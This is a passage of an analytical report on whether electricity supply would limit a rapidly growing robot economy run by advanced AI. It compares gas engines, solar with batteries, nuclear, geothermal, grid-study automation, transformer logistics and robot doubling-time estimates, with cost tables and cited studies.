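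The economics are different for heavy industry. An aluminium smelter that draws 1 GW makes about 630,000 tonnes a year, worth $1.9 billion at an assumed $3,000 a tonne. The power plant would cost more than two and a half years of the smelter's revenue, before deducting the cost of ore. Smelters would have to wait for cheaper power unless a shortage raised the metal's price several-fold.

Rapid growth would make faster delivery more valuable. If a robot factory could double its own equipment in a year, a year's delay would leave its owner with half as much capacity at every later date. Owners might then pay several times today's prices for a generator that arrived sooner.

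Factories would still have to bid against AI companies for generators. A company earning $100 billion per gigawatt can pay more for an engine than almost any manufacturer, so data centers would tend to get generators first while they are scarce. Factories would get a larger share once AI companies had enough power for all the chips they could buy, or if an AI company decided it would earn more by using its next gigawatt for robots instead of chips.

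## Solar, batteries and nuclear as other sources of supply

A factory owner who can't outbid AI companies for gas engines could buy solar panels and batteries instead. Neither needs turbine blades or large forgings, and manufacturers can already make far more panels and batteries than customers buy. By 2025 solar factories could make roughly 1,200 GW of panels a year, while developers installed 600 to 700 GW. Battery factories could make more than 3,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of lithium-ion cells a year and sold about half that, mostly for cars.

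### Factories, building sites and prices

Solar panels are made from polysilicon, a very pure silicon that manufacturers melt, slice into wafers and turn into cells. Polysilicon plants are chemical works that can take from one to more than three years to build. Cell and panel factories usually take less than two years, and Chinese companies have opened some in under one. World panel-making capacity roughly doubled in the two years to 2024. At the rate turbine makers plan to expand, their capacity would take six or seven years to double.

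Solar farms are also quick to build, because crews can work on many identical rows at once. *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates that combined solar, wind and battery plants take one to two years to build once they have permits and a grid connection. An off-grid plant doesn't need the connection.

The largest test is in Abu Dhabi, where the state-owned developer Masdar is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW. Construction began in October 2025, and Masdar aims to finish as soon as 2027, according to Modern Power Systems' *Aiming for round-the-clock GW-scale PV in Abu Dhabi*. Masdar signed the contract for 7.5 GWh of the batteries only in May 2026, according to their supplier Sungrow (2026), so it evidently expects them to arrive much sooner than a large transformer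 would.

Chinese solar panels sell for around $0.10 a watt. A large battery costs about $125 per kilowatt-hour of storage, including $75 for equipment shipped from China and $50 for installation and connection, according to *Solar has become dispatchable anytime at low cost* (Balkan Green Energy News). Dardour and Zamora (2026), in an IRENA report, give a cost of about $140 per kilowatt-hour for 2025, nearly 30 percent less than a year earlier.

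### Trade barriers

China has more than 80 percent of the world's capacity for making solar panels and battery cells, so other countries can expand quickly only if they can buy from China. The United States charges a 50 percent tariff on Chinese solar cells and further duties on cells from several Southeast Asian countries. American factories can assemble more than 60 gigawatts of panels a year but make only a few gigawatts of the cells inside them.

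American buyers pay nearly three times the Chinese price for panels. The difference would add roughly $1 billion to the cost of a plant with 6 GW of panels, which is noticeable but not prohibitive. Dardour and colleagues estimate that solar power with enough batteries to meet 95 percent of a constant demand cost $113 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in Las Vegas in 2025, compared with $54 to $82 at good sites elsewhere. They attribute the gap mainly to financing, connection charges and permitting, so removing the tariffs would close only part of it.

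A government that wanted to build quickly could suspend its tariffs on solar panels and batteries in a day, but China might refuse to sell them to a rival during a race for strategic advantage. The rival would then have to build its own supply chain, which would probably take two to four years even with plenty of money.

### Supplying 1 GW around the clock

Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) calculates what it would take to supply a steady 1 GW in Las Vegas. On an average day, 5 GW of fixed panels are enough, which implies a capacity factor of a little over 20 percent. The plant it models has 6 GW of panels, to allow for days with less sun, and 17 GWh of batteries. It would meet 97 percent of demand over a year.

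| | For 1 GW at 97% |
|---|---|
| Panels | 6 GW, or about 10 million panels |
| Batteries | 17 GWh |
| Land | 101 square kilometres |
| Cost of panels, installed | $4.2 billion |
| Cost of batteries, installed | $2.4 billion |

The land figure assumes 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, the allowance in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). The costs use IRENA's averages of $708 per kilowatt for solar in 2024 and $140 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. The total of $6.6 billion is close to the Abu Dhabi plant's expected cost of $5.9 billion. An on-site gas plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing and burns up to $320 million of fuel a year. At that rate, five years of fuel would make up the $1.6 billion difference from solar and batteries.

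The middle estimate of the power needed for 100 million robots and their factories is 1,100 GW, and supplying it would take about 111,000 square kilometres of land, the area of Virginia. The US Southwest has suitable sites for more than 1,200 GW of off-grid supply, according to *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, an article in North American Clean Energy by five people from the solar, climate and site-selection businesses. Land would therefore be a serious constraint if all the supply were built in the Southwest, but a small one if it were spread around the world.

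Idle factories could make about 550 GW of panels and 1,500 GWh of batteries a year. In Ember's proportions, these would together equip about 90 GW of round-the-clock supply a year, enough for eight million robots and their factories. By comparison, the gas turbine industry makes about 67 GW a year in total. The real figure for solar would be lower than 90 GW, because some idle production lines are obsolete and most sites are cloudier than Las Vegas.

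### The last few percent

The same 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries would meet 99 percent of a constant demand in Muscat, Oman, but only 62 percent in Birmingham, England. Ember thinks reaching 100 percent would probably be uneconomical anywhere.

Suppose, for example, that cloudy weather cuts the panels' output to a third of normal for three days. The 6 GW plant's average output then falls from about 1.2 GW to 0.4 GW, leaving it 43 GWh short over the three days. A full battery covers 17 GWh of the shortfall. Batteries for the other 26 GWh would cost $3.6 billion, more than half the price of the original plant, and might be needed only a few times a year.

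Average sunshine is a poor guide to the cost of solar power. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets almost the same sunlight over a year. Power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the Californian one, because the Californian site's worst five-day stretches have much less sun.

Extra panels help more than extra batteries alone, since batteries need something to recharge them. In Dardour and colleagues' model of Las Vegas, adding only batteries becomes prohibitively expensive beyond about 86 percent reliability. With more panels as well, 95 percent reliability costs $113 per MWh. At the cheapest Chinese site for each reliability level, the cost rises from $30 per MWh at 90 percent to $46 at 99 percent. Wind helps too, because it often blows when the sun isn't shining. At a windy site in Namibia, adding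 solar panels instead of more wind turbines cut the cost of 95 percent reliability from $95 per MWh to $60.

The simplest remedy is to keep some engines as backup. Covering the worst days takes nearly a gigawatt of them, but at 97 percent solar they would run for the equivalent of only about 260 hours a year at full power. Even generators built from truck engines could last for decades at that rate. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* instead proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns, which suits seasonal gaps but requires the right geology.

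### Studies of off-grid data centers

Published costs for running data centers this way differ by a factor of three. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) designs a plant for a 627 MW data center in West Texas. The plant has 2,705 MW of panels, with a capacity factor of 28.4 percent, and about 9 GWh of batteries. Newkirk and colleagues model a 131 MW data center in the same region.

| Study | Site | Reliability | Cost per MWh |
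|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | Las Vegas | 97% | $104 |
| Dardour and colleagues | Las Vegas | 95% | $113 |
| S&P Global | West Texas | sized for average days | $130 |
| Newkirk and colleagues | West Texas | 99% of hours | $270–330 |
| North American Clean Energy | US Southwest | 90% solar, 10% gas | $23 more than gas alone |

Much of the gap comes from how the studies define reliability and what equipment prices they assume. Newkirk and colleagues count an hour as a failure unless the plant meets the whole load, size the plant for the data center's peak plus a margin, and use American costs. Ember uses world average prices. S&P Global assumes that all the solar power passes through a battery that loses 20 percent of it, which overstates the cost, but ignores cloudy spells, which understates it. A buyer in Texas who wanted 99 percent reliability would probably pay well over $130.

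Counting the wait for a turbine can make solar cheaper than a combined-cycle gas plant, whose cost S&P Global puts at $61 per MWh. Newkirk and colleagues value the time that AI chips would sit idle at $2.40 an hour per chip, the rent each could earn. They assume two years to build a solar plant, four for gas and two and a half to five for a grid connection. Under these assumptions, solar with direct-current wiring, which avoids inverters, is the cheapest option in 85 percent of the continental United States. If gas takes three years, the share falls to about 55 percent.

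As with on-site gas, many factories could afford to pay more to get power sooner, but an aluminium smelter could not. Its revenue is only about $0.21 per kilowatt-hour it uses, which is less than the cost Newkirk and colleagues give for off-grid power in West Texas.

The study leaves out gas engines, which buyers can get in 15 to 24 months. Solar has little speed advantage over them, and its main advantage is that factories can make much more of it. The direct-current design also depends on protective equipment that manufacturers do not yet sell in volume, so early projects might take longer than two years.

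There is little practical experience with this model. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, knew of no data center operating this way in August 2025. By then, the developer Crusoe had started a small one, which took about four months to switch on. According to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, its solar panels and batteries kept it available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, and Crusoe is expanding it from four modular units to 24.

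### Factories that slow down at night

A factory that uses less power at night needs fewer panels and far fewer batteries. If it draws 1 GW for nine hours a day and 0.3 GW for the other 15, it uses 13.5 GWh a day, compared with 24 GWh at a constant 1 GW. Ember's plant, scaled down to match, would need 3.4 GW of panels and 5.1 GWh of batteries, and would cost about $3.1 billion instead of $6.6 billion.

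At $415,000 of equipment and 10 kW of factory power per robot, a 1 GW factory contains about $41 billion of equipment. For most factories, it would make little sense to leave most of that equipment idle for 15 hours a day to save $3.5 billion on the power plant. Slowing down could make sense if batteries are scarce at any price, because 17 GWh of batteries could then serve 3.3 GW of factories that slowed down instead of 1 GW that did not.

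Slowing down works best for processes that use a lot of electricity in cheap equipment, such as splitting water in electrolysers to make hydrogen. A steelworks could run its electrolysers in daylight, store the hydrogen and keep its furnaces going all night. Since most of the electricity in hydrogen-based steelmaking goes into making the hydrogen, this would remove most of the need for batteries.

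### How much China adds in a year

China's buildout of generating capacity in 2025 was the largest by any country. China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to official data in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Total capacity rose by about 539 GW, or 16.1 percent, to 3,890 GW. Thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by 6 percent to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026).

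The table converts these additions into average output, using approximate capacity factors for each country. The US additions are rounded and include rooftop solar.

| | China, added | China, average output | US, added | US, average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 41 GW | 32 GW | 7 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 27 GW | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| Coal and gas | about 90 GW | 43 GW | 5 GW | 3 GW |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | about 15 GW | 7 GW | almost none | almost none |
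| **Total** | **539 GW** | **118 GW** | **43 GW** | **12 GW** |

The United States also added about 15 GW of batteries. China's State Council reports that wind and solar supplied 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2025, which provides a check on the table's figures for China. That share implies a combined capacity factor of about 16 percent. At that rate, the new wind and solar plants would produce an average of 70 GW, close to the table's 68 GW.

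On the middle estimate, China's additions would supply nearly 11 million robots and their factories, while American additions would supply about one million. New coal plants account for more than a third of the Chinese total. Their steam turbines don't need single-crystal blades, and Chinese builders typically finish a plant in two to three years.

China's solar capacity grew by 35 percent in 2025, fast enough to double in 2.3 years. Its total generating capacity from all sources would take 4.6 years to double at the 2025 rate. The average output of all the capacity added that year equals about a tenth of the country's electricity use. An economy doubling every year would need to add about ten times as much.

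China could probably have built faster in 2025 than it chose to. In May alone, developers connected about 93 GW of solar as they rushed to finish before the government changed the pricing rules. They had started many of those projects earlier, so no country could keep up that pace for long without more equipment and crews. Capacity was also already growing faster than demand. The average large power plant ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full output, 312 fewer than the year before, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

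### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants run at capacity factors of around 90 percent and need no gas turbines, but new ones take much longer to build than solar farms. The table lists the targets that the companies announced in 2024 and 2025.

| Plant | Kind | Capacity | Work or agreement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Restart | 835 MW | 2024 | 2027 (target) |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Restart | 615 MW | 2025 | 2029 (target) |
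| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | New, large | 2,200 MW | 2013 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Barakah, UAE | New, large | 5,600 MW | 2012 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Linglong One, China | New, small | 125 MW | 2021 | 2026 (target) |
| Darlington, Ontario | New, small | 300 MW | 2025 | 2030 (target) |

Restarting a closed reactor takes only a few years because the building, reactor vessel and grid connection already exist, but few closed plants are in good enough condition. The American restarts, including Palisades in Michigan, which missed its target of late 2025, total about 2.3 GW. That is enough for fewer than 200,000 robots and their factories.

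The Vogtle reactors took about ten years to build and cost more than $30 billion. China usually takes five to six years per reactor, and Japan completed one in about four in the 1990s, so Vogtle's construction time is not a physical limit. China has recently approved around ten reactors a year, or roughly 12 GW. Expanding much beyond that would require more of the very large forgings used in reactor vessels, and some of the presses that make them also make turbine rotors.

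Developers hope to build small reactors in factories, which could eventually speed up production. Developers first have to finish a working example, obtain licences and win enough orders to justify a production line. Even if Darlington meets its target, small reactors probably won't arrive in large numbers before the mid-2030s.

### Enhanced geothermal power

Conventional geothermal plants need natural underground reservoirs of hot water. Enhanced geothermal developers drill into hot, dry rock, fracture it and pump water through the cracks to collect heat. Fervo Energy's Cape Station in Utah, the largest such project, planned 100 MW for 2026 and another 400 MW by 2028. Drilling could expand quickly because it uses the same rigs and crews as shale gas. If each well added 5 MW and each rig drilled 15 wells a year, 100 rigs would add 7.5 GW a year, using less than a fifth of the American fleet.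 That assumes the wells keep producing heat for decades, which nobody has yet had time to show, and that factories can supply enough of the turbines that turn moderate heat into power.

### What could arrive within three years

By the end of 2029, solar panels with batteries could add tens of gigawatts of average output a year in countries that can buy Chinese equipment, and wind could add more. Coal could also add tens of gigawatts a year in China, and perhaps in other countries that buy Chinese boilers and steam turbines. Reactor restarts and geothermal plants will together supply a few gigawatts, enough to help particular buyers but too little to make much difference to a national buildout.

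Large reactors ordered at the end of 2026 could start operating in the early 2030s in China, but probably not until the late 2030s in the United States if they are built at the pace of Vogtle. Small reactors could contribute significantly to national supply only after about ten years, unless their developers build factories before the first designs are proven. Geothermal power might reach that scale sooner because its developers can use the existing drilling industry.

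## Which delays superintelligent planning could shorten

Solar panels and batteries avoid some of the longest waits, but a fast buildout would still need transformers, skilled crews, permits and, in most places, a grid connection. Today's lead times for these reflect how people order, study and build them. A superintelligent AI, one that plans far better than any human organisation, could greatly shorten some of these waits but hardly change others.

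The table sorts the delays into five kinds. The shortest times are the author's own rough estimates. Each estimate covers only the delay in its row, but a real project would face several of these delays at once.

| Delay | Shortest time (author's estimate) | Evidence | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind other buyers | Weeks for one favoured buyer; 1–3 years for all buyers together | Developers resell turbine slots; factory expansions now take 2–6 years | One buyer pays more or has legal priority; for everyone to benefit, makers must expand before orders arrive |
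| Design, studies and coordination | Days for calculations; 1–3 months in all | Software repeated a two-year grid study in 10 days; engineers designed three huge plants in under three months | The data are complete, and people decide almost as fast as the software calculates |
| Shortage of skilled labour | Months with AI guiding new workers; weeks with plentiful robots | Weak: mostly gaps between average and top workers and firms | Beginners can do skilled work under guidance, or robots match electricians and welders |
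| Physical processes and tests | 1–3 months for a transformer; 9–12 months for a large turbine; 1–3 years for a new blade alloy | Transformer production cycles of 20–80 days; a turbine that reached Egypt nine months after the contract | Parts are in stock and the design is familiar |
| Law, land and consent | Weeks with a determined government; many years without one | A 14-day federal pipeline review; SunZia's 17 years before construction | The government wants the project and opponents cannot block it |

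### Egypt's 14.4 GW

Siemens and two Egyptian partners built three gas-fired plants in Egypt with a total capacity of 14.4 GW. Siemens' *Completion of world’s largest combined cycle power plants in record time* (2018) gives the construction time as 27.5 months. A single 1.2 GW block normally takes about 30 months, and the partners built twelve in parallel.

The 27.5-month figure leaves out much of the work. Siemens' *The Egypt Megaproject* counts the months from the financial close in one place and from the contract in another, but only the financial close fits the dates. Siemens signed the contracts on June 3, 2015, and the financing for the last two plants closed on March 31, 2016. The first turbine had already reached an Egyptian port that month. Siemens announced completion on July 25, 2018, nearly 38 months after signing the contracts.

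Much of the preparation was also done before the contracts were signed. Siemens had been studying Egypt's power system since 2013, and it used a turbine model already in commercial service. The German and Italian export-credit agencies backed the loans, and Egyptian authorities helped clear obstacles because the government badly wanted the plants.

Above all, Siemens had available factory capacity. Its plants in Germany, the United States, Austria and elsewhere had 18 months to make 24 gas turbines, 12 steam turbines and 36 transformers. The order required 16 large gas turbines a year, almost half of what Siemens Energy, which took over the business, could make before its current expansion. If a customer placed the same order in 2026, other buyers would already hold most of those production slots.

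The partners also saved time by running the plants before they were finished. In January 2017, 19 months after the contracts, twelve gas turbines were supplying 4.8 GW without their steam turbines. A smaller project at Attaka went faster. In 2015 Siemens and one of the partners installed four turbines of an older class there, totaling 650 MW, in six months, and the first unit was supplying the grid after 159 days. Siemens had presumably made most of that equipment beforehand.

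The first large turbine took nine months to go from contract to port, and the first unit at Attaka took about five months to start up. These times suggest that a buyer with an open production slot, a site and a gas supply could get power from a large turbine in about 14 months. This estimate is optimistic because Siemens and the government had reached firm agreements three months before they signed the contracts.

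### An emergency transformer in five and a half days

In March 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security, the research institute EPRI, the manufacturer ABB and the utility CenterPoint Energy tested whether they could replace a large transformer within a week. Crews took three 200-megavolt-ampere units out of storage in St. Louis, drove them 900 miles to Houston and switched them on. The drill took 5 days and 10 hours, according to *Ready to Roll* (T&D World, 2013), a CenterPoint manager's account.

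A replacement transformer normally takes about a year to schedule, design and build, then four weeks or more to deliver and install, according to EPRI's *The Role of Recovery Transformers in an Integrated HILF Event Strategy* (2012). *Prototype Recovery Transformer and Ballistic Protection Solutions Offer Practical Solutions* (Stiegemeier, 2016) puts the manufacturing time at 12 to 24 months. Stiegemeier led the ABB team that designed the emergency transformers.

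The drill did not include manufacturing, because ABB had already built the transformers. The substation also already had a foundation, circuit breakers and control panels. CenterPoint supplied 35 experienced technicians, each with a planned sequence of tasks. The drill is therefore a record for delivery and installation, and provides almost no evidence of how quickly a factory could make a transformer.

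Much of the time saved came from the design. Three single-phase units replaced one large three-phase transformer, and each weighed about 57 tonnes, roughly half the usual weight of a single-phase unit. Permits to move them by road took hours instead of weeks, because the states did not have to check every bridge. One unit came with its own base and could stand on compacted gravel, so nobody had to wait for concrete to harden.

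However, the design gave the emergency transformers twice the impedance (resistance to alternating current) of their neighbours. Transformers connected in parallel share current in inverse proportion to their impedance, so the emergency units never carried more than half of their rated load in their first year.

A stock of such units would be valuable after an attack or a storm, but much less useful to an economy that doubled every year, because a stock big enough for one year's growth would last only about six months the next year.

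### Moving up the queue

Neither project had to wait behind other buyers, and planning alone cannot give everyone that advantage. An AI could match each turbine slot with a site ready for it and identify speculative reservations, which account for at most about two years of GE Vernova's queue.

Better planning could also help factories expand sooner. Hitachi Energy's Bruno Melles told pv magazine that long-term framework agreements help the company decide when to invest. Under these agreements, a customer commits to a target volume instead of ordering project by project. An AI that could forecast demand for hundreds of sites could make such commitments years earlier, and the manufacturer could start on a new factory before anyone had chosen the sites. The manufacturer would still have to trust the forecast, or make the customer pay if it was wrong.

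### Ten days instead of two years

Grid studies provide the best measured evidence that software can shorten planning. MISO uses Pearl Street Technologies' SUGAR program to automate much of the impact study, from building the grid model to choosing upgrades.

FERC commissioner Rosner told the grid operators in *Interconnection Automation Letter* that one such program took 10 days to reproduce a manual study that had taken nearly two years, with largely similar results. Webinar answers published by the engineers' association ESIG (2025) put the match between SUGAR and MISO's earlier analysis at 99.2 percent. The comparison probably overstates the software's performance a little, because engineers had already corrected much of the data during the original study.

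MISO has since used SUGAR on live projects. Westphal (2025), in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, credits it with letting MISO finish the first phase of studies for its 2022 group in July 2025. SUGAR chooses upgrades by rules that engineers wrote, so this gain did not need anything close to superintelligence.

The whole process has not sped up nearly as much. MISO schedules 100, 105 and 60 days for its three study phases and 108 days for negotiating the agreement, a total of 373 days. If software did each study in 10 days, the total would fall to 138 days. In practice, Westphal says, groups take three to four years because late withdrawals still force restudies.

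Delays continued after MISO began using the software. RTO Insider's *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again* (2026) reported new delays for the groups that entered in 2022, 2023 and 2025. MISO had expected delays to groups totalling about 125 GW without rule changes that FERC approved in November, according to Howland's *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (2026). Howland's *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (2026) reported that the trade group Advanced Energy United had found no evidence by June that grid operators more broadly were processing requests faster.

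Faster restudies could eventually break this cycle. Rosner notes that software vendors report cutting restudies from weeks or months to days or less. If an operator could rerun the whole study overnight, one developer's withdrawal would barely delay the others. Developers would still need time to arrange financing and decide whether to go ahead, unless AI did that work too.

Other operators have reported fewer results so far. PJM is using an AI tool from Google to review applications and will evaluate its effect during the current group of studies (PJM, *Over 700 new generation projects accepted into first cycle*, 2026). SPP and Hitachi aim to cut analysis time by 80 percent (Hitachi, 2025). ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning (Walton, *Machine Learning Curves*, 2026).

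Even instant connection studies would not speed up many projects. In October 2025, 59.2 GW of projects in MISO's region had signed connection agreements but were not yet operating because they were waiting for equipment, money, permits or construction.

### Guided workers and robot electricians

Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before robots can replace them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would tell each one what to do next and correct mistakes as they happened. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Roughly a factor of two would come from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, a factor of three from running firms better, and a factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

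The power industry would probably gain much less than that at first. Forethought's factors come from differences in pay and productivity across many kinds of firms, and some of those differences may overlap. A turbine factory that is short of castings also gains little from faster assemblers.

The benefit would vary by task. An AI could help a beginner find a fault in a control panel, because most of the difficulty is knowing where to look. Welding a high-pressure pipe or winding a large coil also takes manual skill, which people gain only through practice. Even where an AI's guidance is enough, licensing laws may require a qualified electrician. Brun and Kurz's view that a turbine workforce takes years to rebuild is still credible, though they were writing about the AI tools of 2025.

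Robots able to replace electricians and welders would make a much larger difference, but they are a much bigger assumption. Robots have welded car bodies for decades in factories, where each joint arrives in the same place. On a building site, a robot would have to climb to the joint, work in a cramped space and cope with pipes that don't quite line up. Prefabricated modules, which some private power plants already use, would move more of the work into factories, where robots could do it sooner.

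Building the Egyptian plants took 145 million working hours, or about 10,000 per megawatt, with up to 24,500 people on the three sites at once. The same number of robots, working at human speed for 8,000 hours a year, would work those hours in about nine months, though some steps would still have to wait for others.

At Egypt's rate, building gas plants to power 100 million robots and their factories would take about 12 billion hours of labor, or a year's work for 1.5 million robots. Once robots could do this work, a small fraction of them could build the power plants for the rest.

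### Why some tests and processes resist speeding up

A metal part under load at high temperature stretches slowly, which engineers call creep, and eventually breaks. They often estimate its life with the Larson–Miller relation. For a given alloy and load:

temperature in kelvins × (20 + log₁₀ of hours to failure) = constant

Suppose a blade alloy has to last 30,000 hours, about three and a half years, at 900°C. According to the formula, an alloy that just meets this target would break after about 3,000 hours at 950°C and 360 hours at 1,000°C. A laboratory could therefore test the alloy at 1,000°C and have an answer in about two weeks.

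Tests run above the working temperature may give the wrong estimate of how long a nickel alloy will last. These alloys get much of their strength from tiny particles inside the metal, which grow or dissolve faster as the temperature rises, so a hot test can underestimate or overestimate the alloy's life. Engineers therefore want some long tests close to the working temperature. More furnaces would let them test more alloys at once but would not shorten a three-year test.

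Long tests delay new alloys more than they delay new factories. A foundry casting an established alloy mostly has to show that its metal matches the metal already in service, which takes weeks or months of testing.

Drying a transformer's insulation is limited by how fast water diffuses out of the paper and pressboard. The drying time rises roughly with the square of the insulation's thickness. Heat speeds up drying, but too much breaks down the cellulose that gives the paper its strength. If workers stop too early, the remaining water can form bubbles when the transformer runs hot.

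Changing a transformer's design can shorten such steps. Filling a conventional transformer with oil and commissioning it takes about four days. According to T&D World, oil servicing for the emergency units took less than a quarter of the usual time because the units were small and their coils had spent little time out of oil. Technicians could also connect the bushings without entering the tank, so less moisture got in.

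Slow processes also need not limit total output. An oven that takes five days per transformer can dry 73 a year, and ten ovens can dry 730.

#### Simulation and accepting more failures

Simulation can replace a test when engineers understand both the physics and the material well. They can already calculate the electric fields and short-circuit forces in a transformer quite accurately. Creep in turbine blades is harder to predict because failure often starts at a pore or stray crystal that a model leaves out. A superintelligent AI could probably learn a lot from blades that have spent years in service, but it would have less data on an entirely new alloy.

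A buyer in a hurry could skip some tests and accept more failures. For transformers, the time saved would not be worth the added failures, because factory testing takes only days or weeks out of a wait of more than two years. For turbine blades, skipping tests could save years, but if every turbine in a new fleet had the same flawed alloy, many of them could fail within a few months of each other.

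Running the turbines cooler would be a safer way to skip the long tests. By the Larson–Miller relation, the alloy in the example would last more than ten times as long at 850°C as at 900°C. The owner would lose some power and efficiency but gain a wide margin for error. Better inspection would help too. EPRI's turbine experts told POWER magazine that resonance testing, which compares how parts vibrate, has helped them find defective parts early.

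### Law, land and consent

Governments can speed up approvals without any new technology. In July 2025 FERC allowed MISO to create a fast lane for power plants that the region needed soon. By late May 2026, 25 projects totalling about 11 GW had completed their connection agreements, and 15 more, with about 8 GW, were close, according to MISO's *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026). The process took less than a year, compared with three to four years in the ordinary queue. But a fast lane depends on leaving most projects out, so it cannot shorten the wait for all of them.

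Transmission lines are harder to speed up. In the same filing, MISO gives a typical schedule of 6 to 10 years for its large regional lines. A group of utilities had complained that competitive bidding to build the lines adds 16 to 20 months, but MISO says that figure is exaggerated. Even if the utilities are right, abolishing the bidding would leave most of the wait.

An AI could prepare permit applications in hours, compare thousands of routes and predict which agency would object to each one. SunZia's developers might have avoided years of trouble if they had known in 2006 what the Defense Department would say about the missile range. But a better plan cannot satisfy a landowner who does not want a line at any price, or a state that gains nothing from it. Someone would have to buy them out, go around them or override them, and how quickly that happened would be a political choice.

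### Scarce machines and redesign

The hardest problem for an AI planner is that the machines factories need are also scarce. Machinery for transformer factories takes two to four years to arrive, and Brun and Kurz, writing in Turbomachinery International, describe long waits for the machinery used to make turbines.

These waits can add up. Suppose a turbine maker needs blades from a new foundry, the foundry needs vacuum furnaces, and the furnace maker needs larger machine tools. If each step takes 18 months and none can start before the previous one ends, even the best plan can't deliver the first extra blade in less than four and a half years.

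An AI could shorten part of the delay in expanding equipment factories by finding suitable machines in closed factories, or in factories making less valuable goods. GE Vernova's expansion involves roughly 400 machines, a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of machine tools made worldwide each year. Reusing machines would work for lathes and milling machines, but much less well for giant forging presses, coil-winding machines and the largest vacuum ovens.

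AI could also redesign products to need fewer scarce parts. For example, engineers could lower a turbine's gas temperature enough for blades of ordinary cast alloy to survive, which would avoid single-crystal casting. If efficiency fell from 37 to 30 percent, fuel for one gigawatt would cost about $80 million a year more at a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units. That is less than 1 percent of revenue for an AI data center earning $10 billion a year. The turbine would still need a forged rotor, so the shortage of forgings would remain.

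Existing turbines could also produce more power. EPRI is studying upgrades that might raise output by 10 percent or more, and owners already use methods such as inlet fogging, which sprays mist to cool the incoming air and make it denser. A 10 percent gain on 400 GW of turbines would add 40 GW, more than half of what the world's turbine factories make in a year.

Redesigning equipment to use more plentiful parts has two weaknesses. A part may be plentiful only because demand for it is low, and a buildout that doubled every year would soon use up the surplus. New designs also have to pass slow tests that familiar ones have already passed. For the first few years, an AI trying to expand industry quickly would therefore do best to use proven substitutes, such as piston engines, solar panels and transformers split into single-phase units, while it tested more ambitious designs.

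## Whether power supply would limit the growth of a robot economy

Engines, solar panels and split transformers could get a buildout started. Whether power would limit it later depends on whether the makers of power equipment can expand as fast as the robot population.

### How fast robots might multiply

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's machines, directed by cheap and plentiful AI.

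One estimate measures how quickly factories could copy themselves. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value had gone into copying the equipment:

doubling time = value of equipment ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect superhuman management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

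Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a robot would take to earn the cost of its own construction, though they trust this method less than the first. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied so fast would soon need new factories. If robots doubled every two years, owners would have to recover a factory's cost in two years instead of the current ten, which would make factory space five times as expensive. Hurried construction also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

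The factor of two to four for better management is a guess, and without it the first method gives a doubling time of about two years. The note's appendix also gives a more cautious estimate than its main text, saying that initial doublings would probably take "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at some point, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. A doubling time of one to three years seems reasonable for a robot economy run by very capable AI.

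Current robot production is a poor guide to how fast a robot economy could grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. It warns that humanoid production is growing from a tiny, anomalous base, and it assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion.

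Neither of Forethought's methods includes the power supply. The $5.4 trillion covers manufacturers' own equipment but not the power stations that serve them. Each new robot would need about $73,000 of generating equipment and batteries, assuming the middle estimate of 11 kW per robot and $6.6 billion per gigawatt of round-the-clock solar power. This would add 17 percent to the $415,000 of factory equipment per worker, so a doubling that would have taken a year would take 14 months.

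If factories also replaced all the fuel they burn with electricity, each robot would need up to $270,000 of power equipment, and a doubling that would otherwise take one year would take about 20 months. Power equipment would then be a large expense, though it would still cost less than the factories. These figures assume that the equipment is available at today's prices.

### Where forecasters and sceptics expect the limit

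*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario in which AI surpasses humans at all tasks during 2027. The writers thought that the change could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. *AI 2027* projected that AI would need 38 GW of peak power worldwide in 2026, including 33 GW in the United States, or 2.5 percent of American generating capacity. AI data centers probably needed 50 to 60 GW by late 2026, so the projection seems to have been too low, although the definitions may differ.

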